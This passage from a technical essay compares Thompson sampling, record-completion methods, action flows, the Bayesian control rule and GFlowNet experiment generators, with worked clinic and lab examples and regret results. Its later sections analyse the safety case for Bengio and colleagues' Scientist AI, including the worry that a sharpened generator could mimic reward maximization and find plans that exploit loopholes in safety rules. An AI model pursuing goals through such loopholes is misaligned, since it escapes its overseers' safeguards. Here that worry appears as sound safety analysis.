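
Here ε measures how far the joint predictions for τ rounds are from the ideal ones, using the average logarithm of the ratio between the ideal and the actual probability. The first term is a bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second is a constant loss at every step, due partly to simulating too few rounds and partly to errors in the predictions. With four treatments, it takes 80,000 simulated rounds to bring the first part of that loss down to 0.01 per patient in the bound. The bound covers the worst case, and in the clinic about a hundred rounds would usually be enough to tell the best treatment from D.

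Researchers disagree about whether joint predictions need a separate test. Wen and colleagues cite a claim by Wang and co-workers that, in practice, the scores for joint predictions depend almost entirely on the scores for single ones. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for deep learning methods, supports the opposite view, because a clear difference between the methods appeared when it scored ten predictions jointly. The test problem was simple and artificial, so the result shows that the two scores can diverge, but not how often they do in real applications.

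### Completing the record

Wen and colleagues still need a prior over success rates to interpret the simulated outcomes. They suggest a version that takes less computation because it only averages those outcomes for each action, and conjecture that a similar bound would hold. Cai and colleagues develop a closely related method using only a model that predicts outcomes, and prove a bound for it.

They start from a table with a row for each action and a column for each time step. In the clinic, the cell for treatment B and patient 7 contains what would happen if patient 7 received B. The clinic only ever sees one cell per column, since each patient gets one treatment. On this view, the clinic is uncertain because most of the table is missing. If it had the whole table, it could read off which treatment does best. To choose a treatment for the next patient, the algorithm does the following:

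1. Copy the outcomes observed so far into an empty table.
2. Pick a missing cell, ask the model for the probabilities of its possible outcomes given all the cells already filled, draw one outcome and write it in.
3. Repeat until the table is full.
4. Apply the payoff function to every cell, average each row, and take the treatment with the highest average.
5. Observe the real outcome, keep it, and throw the generated cells away.

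Before the first patient, the table is empty. Suppose the model fills the row for A first. It gives the first cell a 0.5 probability of recovery. If the draw is a recovery, the probability for the second cell is 0.82, and after a few more cells the probability settles near 0.9 or 0.1. Half of all generated tables have a row for A that averages about 0.9. Given such a row, the model predicts recovery rates of about 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.6 for D, so A has the best row. In the other half, the first cell for B has a 0.52 probability of recovery, and the row for B settles near 0.8 or 0.1. If the table is long, A has the best row in about 50 per cent of generated tables, B in 30 per cent and C in 20 per cent.

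These are the probabilities of Thompson sampling, although the model has no list of causes to draw from. Each generated cell narrows what the later cells can plausibly be, until the table looks like the record of an outbreak with one particular cause. Cai and colleagues show that this works for any joint distribution of outcomes. By the chain rule of probability, filling the cells one by one from the correct conditional probabilities produces a table with the same distribution, given the data, as the real one. The best action on the generated table therefore has the same distribution as the best action on the real table.

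The table needs many columns for this to work in the clinic. Some earlier methods generate only one outcome per action and take the action whose outcome looks best, so they draw an outcome instead of a hypothesis. If ties go to A, a clinic using such a method passes over the right treatment for about 7 per cent of patients even after it has learned that the cause is h1, and more data will never reduce that share. Cai and colleagues report that such methods can lose a constant amount per step for this reason, and that simple algorithms without a large model eventually do much better. The number of columns brings back a mild kind of horizon, because "best" now means best over that many patients.

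The payoff function is one line of ordinary code that converts outcomes into payoffs, and the search is another that compares the row averages. The model's training involves neither. If the model already predicts side effects, a clinic could count them as well as cures by changing only the first line. The code could also apply other rules to the completed tables. Cai and colleagues describe versions that generate many tables and choose optimistically, or that plan ahead by adding a hypothetical result to the model's context.

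*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) covers problems in which each case has its own features, such as a patient's age. The model then also generates the features of future patients. The search is harder because the algorithm has to find a good policy, which assigns a treatment to each kind of patient, rather than a single best row.

With a correct model and payoffs between 0 and 1, the average regret per step is at most √(K log K / (2T)), which is the bound for ordinary Thompson sampling when every action is equally likely to be best. The bound holds even if the distribution of outcomes changes over time, which relaxes an assumption from the previous section. However, it compares the algorithm only with the best single action over the whole period. If the illness mutated halfway through the outbreak, an algorithm that matched the best fixed treatment might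 still do much worse than one that switched treatments.

Real models are only approximately correct. For an approximate model, Cai and colleagues prove that the average regret per step is at most

√(K log K / (2T)) + √(K/2 × excess loss).

The excess loss is the average difference between the log probability that the true distribution gives a whole sequence of outcomes for one action and the log probability that the model gives it. With four actions and 1,000 steps, the first term is about 0.05. An excess loss of 0.005 nats for the entire sequence adds another 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only for very good predictors. Still, it connects the quality of the choices to something developers can estimate in advance from recorded data. Many reinforcement learning results also multiply the error by a factor for how much the system's own choices change the data it sees, but this guarantee has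 no such factor.

Unlike the simpler bound, the proof assumes that the order of the outcomes does not matter and that results for one action carry no information about another. The clinic violates the second assumption, because a recovery on A makes B less likely to work. The result is also an average over problems of the kind that produced the training data, so it offers little reassurance about a scientific question unlike any in that data.

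The second term does not shrink as T grows, for a reason that applies to all Thompson sampling with learned beliefs. The rule rarely tries an action that the model gives little chance of being best. If that chance is below 1 in T, the rule tries the action less than once on average over the whole period. This avoids many wasted trials when the model is right. Cai and colleagues give the example of a news site with many new articles, where a model can use the headlines to rule out most of them at once. But if the model wrongly rules out an action, the rule never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

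### Learning the answer in advance

Completing a table for four treatments and 1,000 patients can take almost 4,000 predictions for a single choice. Another approach is to train a network to choose an action directly from the history. Each training example is a simulated history of experiments, labelled with the action that was best in that simulation. Lee and co-workers introduced one such network, the decision-pretrained transformer, in 2023.

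This is still ordinary prediction, but the network predicts the best action. Suppose thousands of simulated outbreaks share the same history, and A was best in 82 per cent of them. A network that minimizes its prediction error will learn to give A a probability of 0.82 after that history. If the simulated causes are drawn with their prior probabilities, this is also the posterior probability that A is best, so drawing an action from the network's output is Thompson sampling. Each call gives one action without a search, because the search for the best action was already done when the training labels were made.

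Kobiela and Gutmann show in detail where the labels can come from. In one of their test problems, a laboratory wants bacteria to produce as much of a fluorescent protein as possible. The action is how strongly to switch on the protein's gene. Switching it on too strongly overloads the cell and lowers the yield. A simulator with 22 coupled equations predicts the yield, but the prediction depends on three unknown quantities: how efficiently the cell uses nutrients, how fast its protein-making machinery attaches to the gene's messenger molecules, and how fast it detaches from them. A hypothesis is a set of values for these three quantities.

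The training takes place before the laboratory has any data:

1. *Train a policy.* The program draws values for the unknown quantities from the prior, shows them to a neural network, and lets the network pick an action. The simulator returns an outcome, which yields a reward. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, then adjusts the network towards actions that earned more. After training, the network maps any hypothesis to a nearly optimal action.
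2. *Simulate histories.* The program draws a new hypothesis, keeps it fixed, and simulates a few experiments under it. Half of the actions in these experiments are random. The other half are approximate Thompson samples.
3. *Label the histories.* The program gives the hypothesis behind each history to the trained policy, and the policy's action becomes the label.
4. *Fit the action flow.* A second network learns to predict the label from the history. It is a normalizing flow, which turns random noise into samples from a learned distribution and can also calculate how probable each sample is. The program trains a separate flow for each round of experiments, because later rounds have longer histories.

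In the laboratory, scientists enter their results so far, and the action flow draws the next setting. Kobiela and Gutmann also train a parameter flow, which draws a hypothesis instead of an action and passes it to the policy from the first step. In one plotted example, the two methods give nearly the same distribution of actions, and both worked on their simulated test problems.

In the fourth step, the network learns to predict labels without any reward, but those labels come from a policy that reinforcement learning trained to maximize protein yield. The optimization now happens before deployment, and its results are stored in the weights. If the policy picks a poor setting for some combination of the unknown quantities, the action flow learns to reproduce that mistake. Laboratory results can change how probable each hypothesis is, but they can't correct the action that the flow has learned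 to pair with it.

Reinforcement learning has a narrow role here. The policy makes one choice for a known hypothesis and receives its reward immediately, so training does not reward it for influencing later events. This makes it very different from the open-ended agents that worry Bengio and colleagues. But the example shows that a system whose networks are trained only to predict in the last stage can still depend on reward maximization in an earlier one. To tell whether a system does, one has to know how its training targets were produced.

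### The system's own actions are not evidence

In the second step of this procedure, Kobiela and Gutmann base the Thompson samples in a simulated history only on what an experimenter could have known at that point, never on the true hypothesis behind the simulation. If the policy had used the true hypothesis to choose actions, every action would have revealed it, and the network would have learned to infer the hypothesis from the actions. In the laboratory, where the actions come from the network's own draws, it would then have treated its own guesses as evidence about the hypothesis.

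Ortega and Braun analyse this problem in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008). They assume that a designer has a set of possible environments and, for each one, a controller that works well in it. The designer wants to combine these into one system that behaves as much as possible like the right controller, without knowing which that is. They explain that the obvious solution goes wrong because the system produces its own actions. That solution treats each pair of environment and controller as a hypothesis about the whole stream of actions and observations, and updates on everything in the stream with Bayes' rule.

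In the clinic, the controller for h1 always gives A, the one for h2 gives B, and the one for h3 gives C. Suppose the first draw is h2, so the patient receives B. Under the obvious solution, the system then updates on the fact that someone gave B. This has probability 1 under h2 and 0 under the other two hypotheses, so the probability of h2 rises from 0.3 to 1 before anyone knows whether the patient recovered. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from 0, so the clinic gives B to every later patient, whatever the results. If the cause is h1, B will cure one patient in five. Averaged over all causes and first draws, the success rate stays at 0.41, the same as for the first patient.

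The correct method is to treat the action as an *intervention*. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts the connection between the variable and its usual causes. The clinic's choice of B came from a random draw, not from the illness, so it carries no information about the illness. The patient's response to B does. The posterior is therefore

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × product over steps of P(outcome | hypothesis, action taken, earlier history).

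The actions appear only as conditions, to the right of the bar. The faulty version also multiplies by the probability of the action at each step. Without that factor, giving B leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the patient recovers, the probabilities become 0.28, 0.67 and 0.06. If not, they become 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28, and A is now the most likely choice for the next patient.

Ortega and Braun call this procedure the *Bayesian control rule*. It draws one hypothesis from this posterior and takes the action that the matching controller would take. For slot machines with unknown success rates, this means drawing a rate for each machine and playing the one with the highest, which is Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun prove that with a finite set of hypotheses, the rule comes to act like the right controller under two conditions. The first is a stability condition on how evidence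 builds up. The second is that if two hypotheses make the same predictions while the system follows the right policy, their matching controllers must both follow that policy. Otherwise the system might never see the evidence it needs to choose between them.

Most work on learning systems never mentions interventions, and Ortega and Braun explain why it doesn't need to. If a system calculates which policy is best and adopts it with certainty, the choice has probability 1 whatever the environment is like, so including it in the update changes nothing. Interventions matter when a model predicts actions as well as outcomes, and its predictions of actions depend on the hypothesis. The model of Cai and colleagues predicts only outcomes, so its update has no action probabilities to leave out.

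A general predictor trained on human records is more exposed to the problem. In hospital files, the treatment often is evidence about the illness, because the doctor may have seen a test result that the file leaves out. A predictor that has learned this correctly raises the probability of h2 when a well-informed doctor prescribed B, but it makes a serious mistake if it treats the clinic's own random choice the same way. The scaffold can help by stating in the context that a random draw selected the treatment, but this only works if the predictor has learned what that implies.

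### Where the optimization happens

Some computation has to compare the actions under each hypothesis, or do something equivalent, before anyone can draw an action with the probability that it is best. The methods differ in when this takes place and who can inspect it:

| Method | Where the payoff function enters | Where the search happens | How to change the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking which action is best | Wording of the question | Inside the predictor | Reword the question |
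| Completing the record (Cai and colleagues) | A function in the scaffold | In the scaffold, at every choice | Edit the function |
| Action flow (Kobiela and Gutmann) | Rewards during the policy's training | In training, before any data arrive | Retrain the policy and the action flow |

Optimization can also be hidden in the inference itself. Ortega and Braun (2010) apply their rule to environments with many states in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Controller for Undiscounted Markov Decision Processes*. Each hypothesis there is a list of values rather than a description of how the environment works. The values state how good each action is in each state if the system acts optimally from then on. They imply predictions about the next reward, so the system can test them against the rewards it receives. The system draws a list of values from the posterior and takes the action with the highest value.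 It needs no separate planning step, and the paper describes the actions as by-products of inference. However, the formula that predicts the next reward contains the value of the best action in the following state, so the maximization is built into the definition of the hypotheses.

Of these methods, completing the record comes closest to the division of labour that Bengio and colleagues want. The predictor learns only about outcomes, and a short piece of readable code contains the payoff function and the search. The parameter flow allows the same separation. It can stay as it is when the payoff changes, because the probabilities of the hypotheses given the data do not depend on the payoff. Only the policy that turns hypotheses into actions needs retraining.

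But the code is short and readable only because the clinic has just a few treatments to compare. When the set of possible experiments is very large, such as all the molecules a chemist could make, the code can't loop over every option, so it needs a way to propose candidates.

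## Sampling experiments in proportion to a score

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of feasible small molecules at an estimated 10⁶⁰. No program can score them all, but a program can build a molecule by choosing one part at a time. Twenty choices from a thousand parts allow 10⁶⁰ sequences. A program can build a laboratory protocol in the same way, through choices such as the substances, the doses and the order of the steps.

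A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that makes such choices at random. Training adjusts the probability of each choice until the network produces each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. An object with a score of 6 appears three times as often as one with a score of 2. Emmanuel Bengio and co-workers introduced the method in 2021 and used it to generate molecules that bind to a protein, scoring each molecule by its predicted binding strength.

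Jain and colleagues prefer sampling in proportion to the score over searching for the single best molecule, because the score only approximates what chemists want. The predicted binding may be wrong, and a molecule that binds very well to one protein may also bind to many others and be toxic. Sampling this way produces several different kinds of promising molecule, so a flaw in one kind does not ruin the whole batch.

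### Building an object in balanced steps

Suppose a molecule consists of two blocks, each of which is X or Y, and the order of the blocks does not matter. The three possible molecules, XX, XY and YY, have scores of 1, 2 and 3. The scores add up to 6, so the molecules should appear with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The program builds a molecule by adding one block and then another. It can reach XX and YY in one way each, but it can reach XY in two ways because either block can come first.

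Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, use a similar example to show what can go wrong. If each path's probability were proportional to the score at its end, the four paths would have weights of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and XY would appear in half of all cases instead of a third. The error is much larger for bigger objects. Ten different blocks can be put together in about 3.6 million orders, so a program with this fault would mostly produce the objects that can be built in the most ways.

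GFlowNets correct for this by treating the scores as amounts of water. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, describe a network of pipes that leads from the empty start through the partial objects to the finished ones. Each finished object receives as much water as its score, and at every junction the same amount flows out as flows in. If XY receives half of its two units by way of X and half by way of Y, the flows are as follows:

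| Step | Flow | Probability of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start to X | 2 of 6 | 1/3 |
| Start to Y | 4 of 6 | 2/3 |
| X to XX | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| X to XY | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Y to XY | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |
| Y to YY | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |

The program chooses each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the water. It produces XY with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, as it should.

In a large space nobody can work out the flows directly, so the network has to learn them. Whitammer and colleagues train it on a condition called *trajectory balance*, which must hold for every path from the start s₀ to a finished object x:

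Z × P_F(s₁ | s₀) × … × P_F(x | sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(sₙ₋₁ | x) × … × P_B(s₀ | s₁).

Here R(x) is the score of x and Z is the sum of all scores. P_F is the probability of each building step. For each object, P_B assigns probabilities to the partial objects that could have come just before it. For XY, it assigns 1/2 to X and 1/2 to Y. On the path through Y, the left side is 6 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1 and the right side is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.

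This condition is enough to make the program produce x with probability R(x)/Z, however many paths lead to x. Summing the equation over all paths that end at x shows why. The left side becomes Z times the probability that the program produces x, and the right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to 1.

During training, the network estimates Z and the step probabilities. The program builds an object, takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides of the equation, squares it, and adjusts the network to make the result smaller. This requires the score of the object just built, but not a list of all objects. Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the squared error is zero on every path, the network samples exactly in proportion to the score. Real training visits only a tiny fraction of the paths, so a GFlowNet for molecules or experiments always samples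 approximately, and it can be very inaccurate in regions that training rarely reached.

### The experiment generator

Bengio and colleagues propose a GFlowNet as the experiment generator for the Scientist AI. The object it builds is the specification of an experiment, and the score rises with the experiment's information gain. Calculating the exact gain of every candidate would take too long, so they add a second network that estimates it. The full procedure has six steps:

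1. An exploratory version of the current generator draws a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI draws a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior.
3. It then draws an outcome, on the assumption that the theory is correct and that someone performs the experiment.
4. It calculates the probability of this outcome under the drawn theory and the probability averaged over all theories. The logarithm of their ratio is a training target for the estimator.
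5. The generator trains as a GFlowNet, with a score based on the estimator's output.
6. The generator draws experiments, a guardrail removes the dangerous or unethical ones, and people carry out or simulate the rest.

The targets in the fourth step vary widely between draws. Suppose the candidate experiment is treatment A, the drawn theory is h1, and the simulated patient recovers. The probability of recovery is 0.9 under h1 and 0.5 on average, so the target is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the patient does not recover, it is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. Under h2 or h3, these values are reversed because failure is the likely outcome. Whatever the theory, nine draws in ten therefore give 0.85 bits and one in ten gives −2.32. The average is 0.53 bits, which is the information gain of A. An estimator that minimizes its squared error learns this average, so one call to it can replace thousands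 of simulated outcomes.

The first five steps happen entirely inside the computer, so no patient is treated during them. But the scores are only as good as the posterior used to compute them. If the true cause were a fourth one, under which treatment D usually fails, a trial of D could be very informative but would still score zero.

Bengio and colleagues say only that an experiment's probability should increase with its information gain. The simplest version makes the two proportional. In the clinic, the gains of A, B, C, D and E are 0.53, 0.27, 0.36, 0 and 1.49 bits, which sum to 2.65. Dividing each gain by this sum gives the second row of the table:

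| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, with cures as the payoff | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to information gain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.56 |
| In proportion to its square | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.82 |
| In proportion to its fourth power | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Highest information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The generator favours the laboratory test E, which Thompson sampling never picks.

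Jain and colleagues suggest scoring each experiment by its information gain divided by its cost. If the cost in the clinic is the drop in a patient's chance of a cure from not receiving D, then it is 0.10 for A and 0.60 for E. Leaving out D, which has neither a cost nor a gain, the generator would now pick A with probability 0.53 and E with only 0.25. So whoever defines the cost has a large influence on which experiments are run.

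### Drawing experiments instead of hypotheses

The second step of the generator's training procedure draws a theory from the posterior, as Thompson sampling does. Thompson sampling then chooses the best action under the hypothesis it drew. The generator's training instead averages over many drawn theories to get one score for each experiment, so no single theory determines the choice. The generator then selects an experiment by drawing from the list of experiments.

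The two rules can disagree even when they use the same payoff function. If Thompson sampling used information gain as its payoff, it would draw a hypothesis, treat it as certain, and so give all five experiments a gain of zero. If proportional sampling used average cures as its score, it would pick A to E with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.21, 0.15, 0.35 and 0. It would choose D most often, whereas Thompson sampling never chooses D.

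Another difference is that Thompson sampling's randomness comes from uncertainty, while proportional sampling stays random even when no uncertainty is left. If the clinic knows for certain that the cause is h1, Thompson sampling gives every patient A, because every draw returns h1. Proportional sampling with cures as the score gives A to only half of the patients, since A's score is 0.9 out of a total of 1.8.

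With information gain as the score, certainty causes a different problem, because all the gains are then zero and there are no proportions to sample from. Zero scores also cause a problem in training, because the trajectory balance error contains the logarithm of the score. Whitammer and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant. In the clinic, a constant would make the generator choose among all five options with equal probability after a successful test, so one patient in five would get the test again. The method therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop experimenting and use the results.

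Thompson sampling does have a use in training GFlowNets, where the program must choose which objects to build next and learns little from building the same ones repeatedly. Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, cite several groups that have borrowed exploration methods from reinforcement learning to make this choice. One of them, Rector-Brooks and co-workers (2023), used Thompson sampling. Their program keeps an approximate posterior over building policies, draws a policy from it, and uses that policy to build the next training object. The posterior represents uncertainty about how to build high-scoring objects, not about how experiments will turn out. After training, the network still draws objects in proportion to their scores.

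### Sharpening the scores

The lower rows of the table show what happens when the designer raises every score to a power β before sampling:

P(x) ∝ R(x)^β.

With β = 1, the generator picks E a little more than half the time. With β = 4, it picks E 98 per cent of the time, which is nearly the same as always picking the experiment with the highest gain. Deleu and colleagues express this setting as a temperature, equal to 1/β, so lowering the temperature makes the generator favour high-gain experiments more strongly.

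Designers have good reason to sharpen the distribution by raising the score to a power β, because mediocre molecules can be so numerous that together they take nearly all the probability. Suppose one molecule in a million has a score of 1 and all the others have a score of 0.1. Plain proportional sampling would find the good one about once in 100,000 draws. With β = 8, it would appear in 99 per cent of draws. Tiapkin and colleagues use exponents between 4 and 16 in a test where the program assembles molecules from a library of blocks, with about 10¹⁶ possible states.

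Sharpening also amplifies errors in the score. With β = 8, overestimating an experiment's score by a factor of two makes it 256 times as likely to be chosen. The experiments at the top of the list will then include many whose scores are too high, which is the weakness of maximizing that Jain and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. They mention this as a way to find good explanations when the Scientist AI answers a question, not as a plan for the experiment generator. But both uses rely on the same kind of network, and a single number, the exponent, determines how close it comes to maximizing. So describing a generator as sampling instead of optimizing is not very informative without the exponent and the number of candidates.

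### The equivalence with reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. That policy is usually deterministic or close to it, so at first sight this has little to do with sampling in proportion to a score. But there is a well-known variant, *entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning, that maximizes

expected total reward + α × entropy of the choices.

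The second term is a bonus for acting randomly, and α determines its size. Suppose the clinic makes a single choice, the reward for an experiment is the logarithm of its information gain, and α is 1. Always running E gives a reward of log₂ 1.49 = 0.57 and no bonus. Sampling experiments in proportion to their information gains gives a total of 1.40, the logarithm of the sum of the gains, which is the maximum of the objective.

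Emmanuel Bengio and co-workers pointed out in 2021 that when an object takes several steps to build, giving the reward only at the end brings back the error with XY, because the optimal policy gives each path a probability proportional to the score. For some time, researchers believed the two methods were equivalent only if there was a single way to build each object.

Tiapkin and colleagues proved that the equivalence is general if the rewards include a correction. At each building step, the program receives the logarithm of the backward probability as an extra reward, which is zero or negative. Both paths to XY get log ½ in addition to the final log 2, so each path has a weight of 1 and XY has its correct total of 2. The policy that maximizes the corrected objective with α = 1 is then identical to the GFlowNet's. They also show that the value of any policy is

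log Z − KL(paths of the policy, target paths),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Maximizing the value and matching the target distribution are thus the same task.

The equivalence extends to the algorithms. When a GFlowNet trains on objects it has built itself, trajectory balance gives the same average update, up to a constant factor, as policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method. Deleu and colleagues show that trajectory balance also corresponds to path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, and extend the correction to other temperatures and other ways of spreading the reward over the steps. Tiapkin and colleagues applied an existing reinforcement learning algorithm, Munchausen DQN, to the molecule task. It matched the target distribution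 better than two of the three GFlowNet methods and found a larger number of distinct groups of high-scoring molecules than any of them.

Bengio and colleagues present the Scientist AI's generator as a way to design experiments without reinforcement learning agents, but its training is mathematically a form of reinforcement learning. Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote Deleu and colleagues' paper, which appeared a year before the proposal. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that the entropy-regularized objective differs from the goal of standard reinforcement learning, but sharpening makes the difference smaller because a high exponent has the same effect as a small bonus for randomness.

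The better reply is that nothing that happens in the laboratory can reward the generator for choosing an experiment. The generator acts only by adding parts to a description, and the estimator computes the score from the model's own probabilities before anyone runs the experiment. A reinforcement learning agent in a laboratory would instead receive its reward after acting, and training would strengthen anything it did that raised the reward, whether or not anyone intended it. Bengio and colleagues make this argument for the Scientist AI in general, saying that its training changes only its internal parameters and that its "environment" is purely computational.

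They also consider whether an agent trained in a simulated environment could still learn dangerous behaviour, and they list several differences between such an agent and the Scientist AI. The Scientist AI has no explicit reward signal, maintains many hypotheses at once, keeps no memory between queries, and answers questions of every type, not only questions about how to reach a goal. These points describe the predictor well, but several do not apply to the generator, which has an explicit score and answers only the question of which experiment to run. The generator could still work without memory between queries.

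So the case for the generator's safety depends mostly on where its score comes from and what the score covers. Building an experiment involves a planning objective, since the network chooses an early part for what it makes possible later. In the small example, it starts with Y two times in three because Y can lead to YY. But this planning ends when the description is complete. The score also covers only one experiment, so training does not favour experiments that would make later ones score higher. That would change if the designers used the total information gain over a whole series, as some methods in the first section do. The generator would then learn to choose experiments for their effects on future ones, even if it were trained entirely in simulation.

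Bengio and colleagues concede part of the objection. If someone asks the AI for plans of action, they write, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization", and the dangers of goal-seeking could return without any formal reward. The concern applies to experiments because a detailed experimental protocol is a plan, and a sharpened generator mostly samples plans with very high scores. Bengio and colleagues also worry that a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules could lead the system to plans that exploit loopholes in those rules. They propose guardrails and hypothetical questions in which the AI has no influence on the world, and they would exclude any experiment that tampers with the source of its own information. These safeguards do not change what the generator's training objective favours.

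### Scores that ignore uncertainty

Some researchers have used the same mathematics to choose actions by their expected reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents entropy-regularized reinforcement learning as a form of probabilistic inference. In this framework, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × expected reward).

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the probabilities used in sampling by score generally have little to do with the actual probability that an action is the best one. Sampling by score therefore differs from Thompson sampling, although both choose at random and favour better actions, and the literature describes the score-based probabilities as a posterior over which action is optimal.

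They demonstrate the difference with a problem that has only one unknown. The first of N actions always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. Trying the second action once reveals its reward, and if that is 2, the chooser can keep taking that action and get 2 every time.

Thompson sampling tries the second action with probability 1/2 on the first step, because that is the probability that it is the best action. The exponential rule uses only expected rewards, which are 0 for the second action and about 1 for every other action. With ten actions and β = 1, it tries the second action with probability 0.04. Raising β lowers this probability further, to about 1 in 1,300 at β = 5. Adding more useless actions also lowers it, although they have no bearing on whether the second action is worth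 trying.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare total expected regret. The Bayes-optimal plan tries the second action immediately and has a regret of 1.5, while Thompson sampling has a regret of 2. Soft Q-learning, which follows the exponential rule, has a regret that grows in proportion to the number of actions, even with the best β. They found the same pattern in DeepSea, a grid where the only large reward comes at the end of a long series of moves that each carry a small penalty. Thompson sampling still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not.

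O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the exponential rule by taking the exponential of an action's reward under each hypothesis and then averaging, instead of averaging first. For the second action with β = 1, this gives (e² + e⁻²)/2 = 3.76 instead of e⁰ = 1, because the good case counts for much more than the bad one. The probability of choosing this action from ten rises from 0.04 to 0.13, and with β = 5 it is 0.89, so increasing β now makes the useful experiment more likely. K-learning, an algorithm based on this idea, has regret of at most 2.2 in the problem with one unknown action, and its general regret bound matches the best one for Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors.

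The clinic would have the same problem with the exponential rule. The average payoffs of A and D are 0.50 and 0.60. At β = 20, the rule gives D to 87 per cent of patients and A to 12 per cent. Raising β further makes it give D to everyone, as the greedy rule does, and the clinic stops learning.

The experiment generator does not share this flaw as long as its score is information gain, because that score measures uncertainty about the hypotheses. In the problem with one unknown action, the second action has an information gain of 1 bit and all the others have none. The generator would therefore always try the second action first, as the Bayes-optimal plan does.

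## How well sampled choices work as experiments

The regret bounds concern *cumulative regret*, the total payoff lost over a series of choices. This measure suits a clinic, which has to treat every patient. A laboratory may not mind poor results along the way if its final design is good, so researchers also measure *final regret*, the payoff lost by the action chosen after the experiments end.

### Three experiments in a simulated laboratory

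Kobiela and Gutmann measured both kinds of regret. In their fluorescent-protein problem, a laboratory runs three experiments and then picks a final setting for the gene. They drew 1,000 sets of values for the unknown quantities, treated each as the truth, and used several rules to choose the three experiments. For the final setting, they always picked the one with the highest expected yield, since exploring has no value on the last choice.

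Besides Thompson sampling and random choice, they tested four rules:

- The greedy rule takes the setting with the highest expected yield.
- The information-gain rule takes the experiment that most reduces uncertainty about which setting is best. It ignores any other uncertainty about the bacteria.
- One-step look-ahead simulates the outcome of each experiment and prefers the one after which a new Thompson sample would have the least regret.
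- Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, looks for low regret relative to the information gained.

Each of the four either picked from a set of Thompson samples or searched the full range of settings.

| Rule for the three experiments | Options considered | Regret during the experiments | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Full range | 6.11 | 0.057 |
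| Greedy rule | Thompson samples | 0.96 | 0.105 |
| Thompson sampling | One sample | 1.31 | 0.027 |
| Information gain | Thompson samples | 3.12 | 0.013 |
| Information gain | Full range | 6.62 | 0.009 |
| One-step look-ahead | Full range | 6.09 | 0.007 |
| Information-directed sampling | Thompson samples | 0.88 | 0.012 |

The greedy rule ended with a worse final setting than random choice. Kobiela and Gutmann show why with an example in which the laboratory has made one observation. The setting with the highest expected yield is almost the same as the one already tried, so testing it reveals little. They let each rule make the next choice, then continued with ordinary Thompson samples. The final regret averaged 0.241 after a greedy choice, 0.088 after a Thompson sample and 0.029 after the most informative choice.

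Thompson sampling avoids most of this problem, but information-directed sampling has lower regret both during the experiments and at the end. One-step look-ahead has about a quarter of Thompson sampling's final regret, but nearly five times as much regret during the experiments.

A search of the full range can find very informative settings that are not the best under any hypothesis, such as E in the clinic. Restricting the information-gain rule to Thompson samples excludes these settings. This restriction halves the rule's regret during the experiments and raises its final regret only from 0.009 to 0.013.

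The second problem is the repressilator, a ring of three genes that suppress one another in turn, making protein levels rise and fall. The laboratory adjusts three quantities to get a regular rhythm at a chosen frequency. Molecular noise makes the results vary widely even at the same settings. Across 100 simulated cases, cumulative regret was 1.11 for Thompson sampling, 0.83 for information-directed sampling and 2.05 for information gain. The final regrets, in the same order, were 0.078, 0.090 and 0.051, with standard errors of about 0.02, so those differences could be due to chance.

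Kobiela and Gutmann then allowed only one experiment before the final choice. Choosing that experiment by information gain led to a final regret of 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for the greedy rule and information-directed sampling. Thompson sampling needed one more experiment to reach a similar regret. The standard errors are again large, but the differences go in the same direction as in the first problem.

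Both tests are favourable to all the rules, because the simulated truth came from the same simulator and prior used to train the networks. Real bacteria may behave in ways that the simulator can't represent. Neither test includes a planner for the whole series of experiments, although *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the same group, trains one for these two problems. The loss in performance from sampling instead of planning could therefore be larger than the gap between Thompson sampling and one-step look-ahead.

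### Weighing regret against information

Information-directed sampling can run an experiment that only informs, which Thompson sampling never does. It uses the information ratio from the proof of the regret bound, but calculates it for each action separately:

Ψ(a) = (expected regret of a)² / (information gain of a about the best action).

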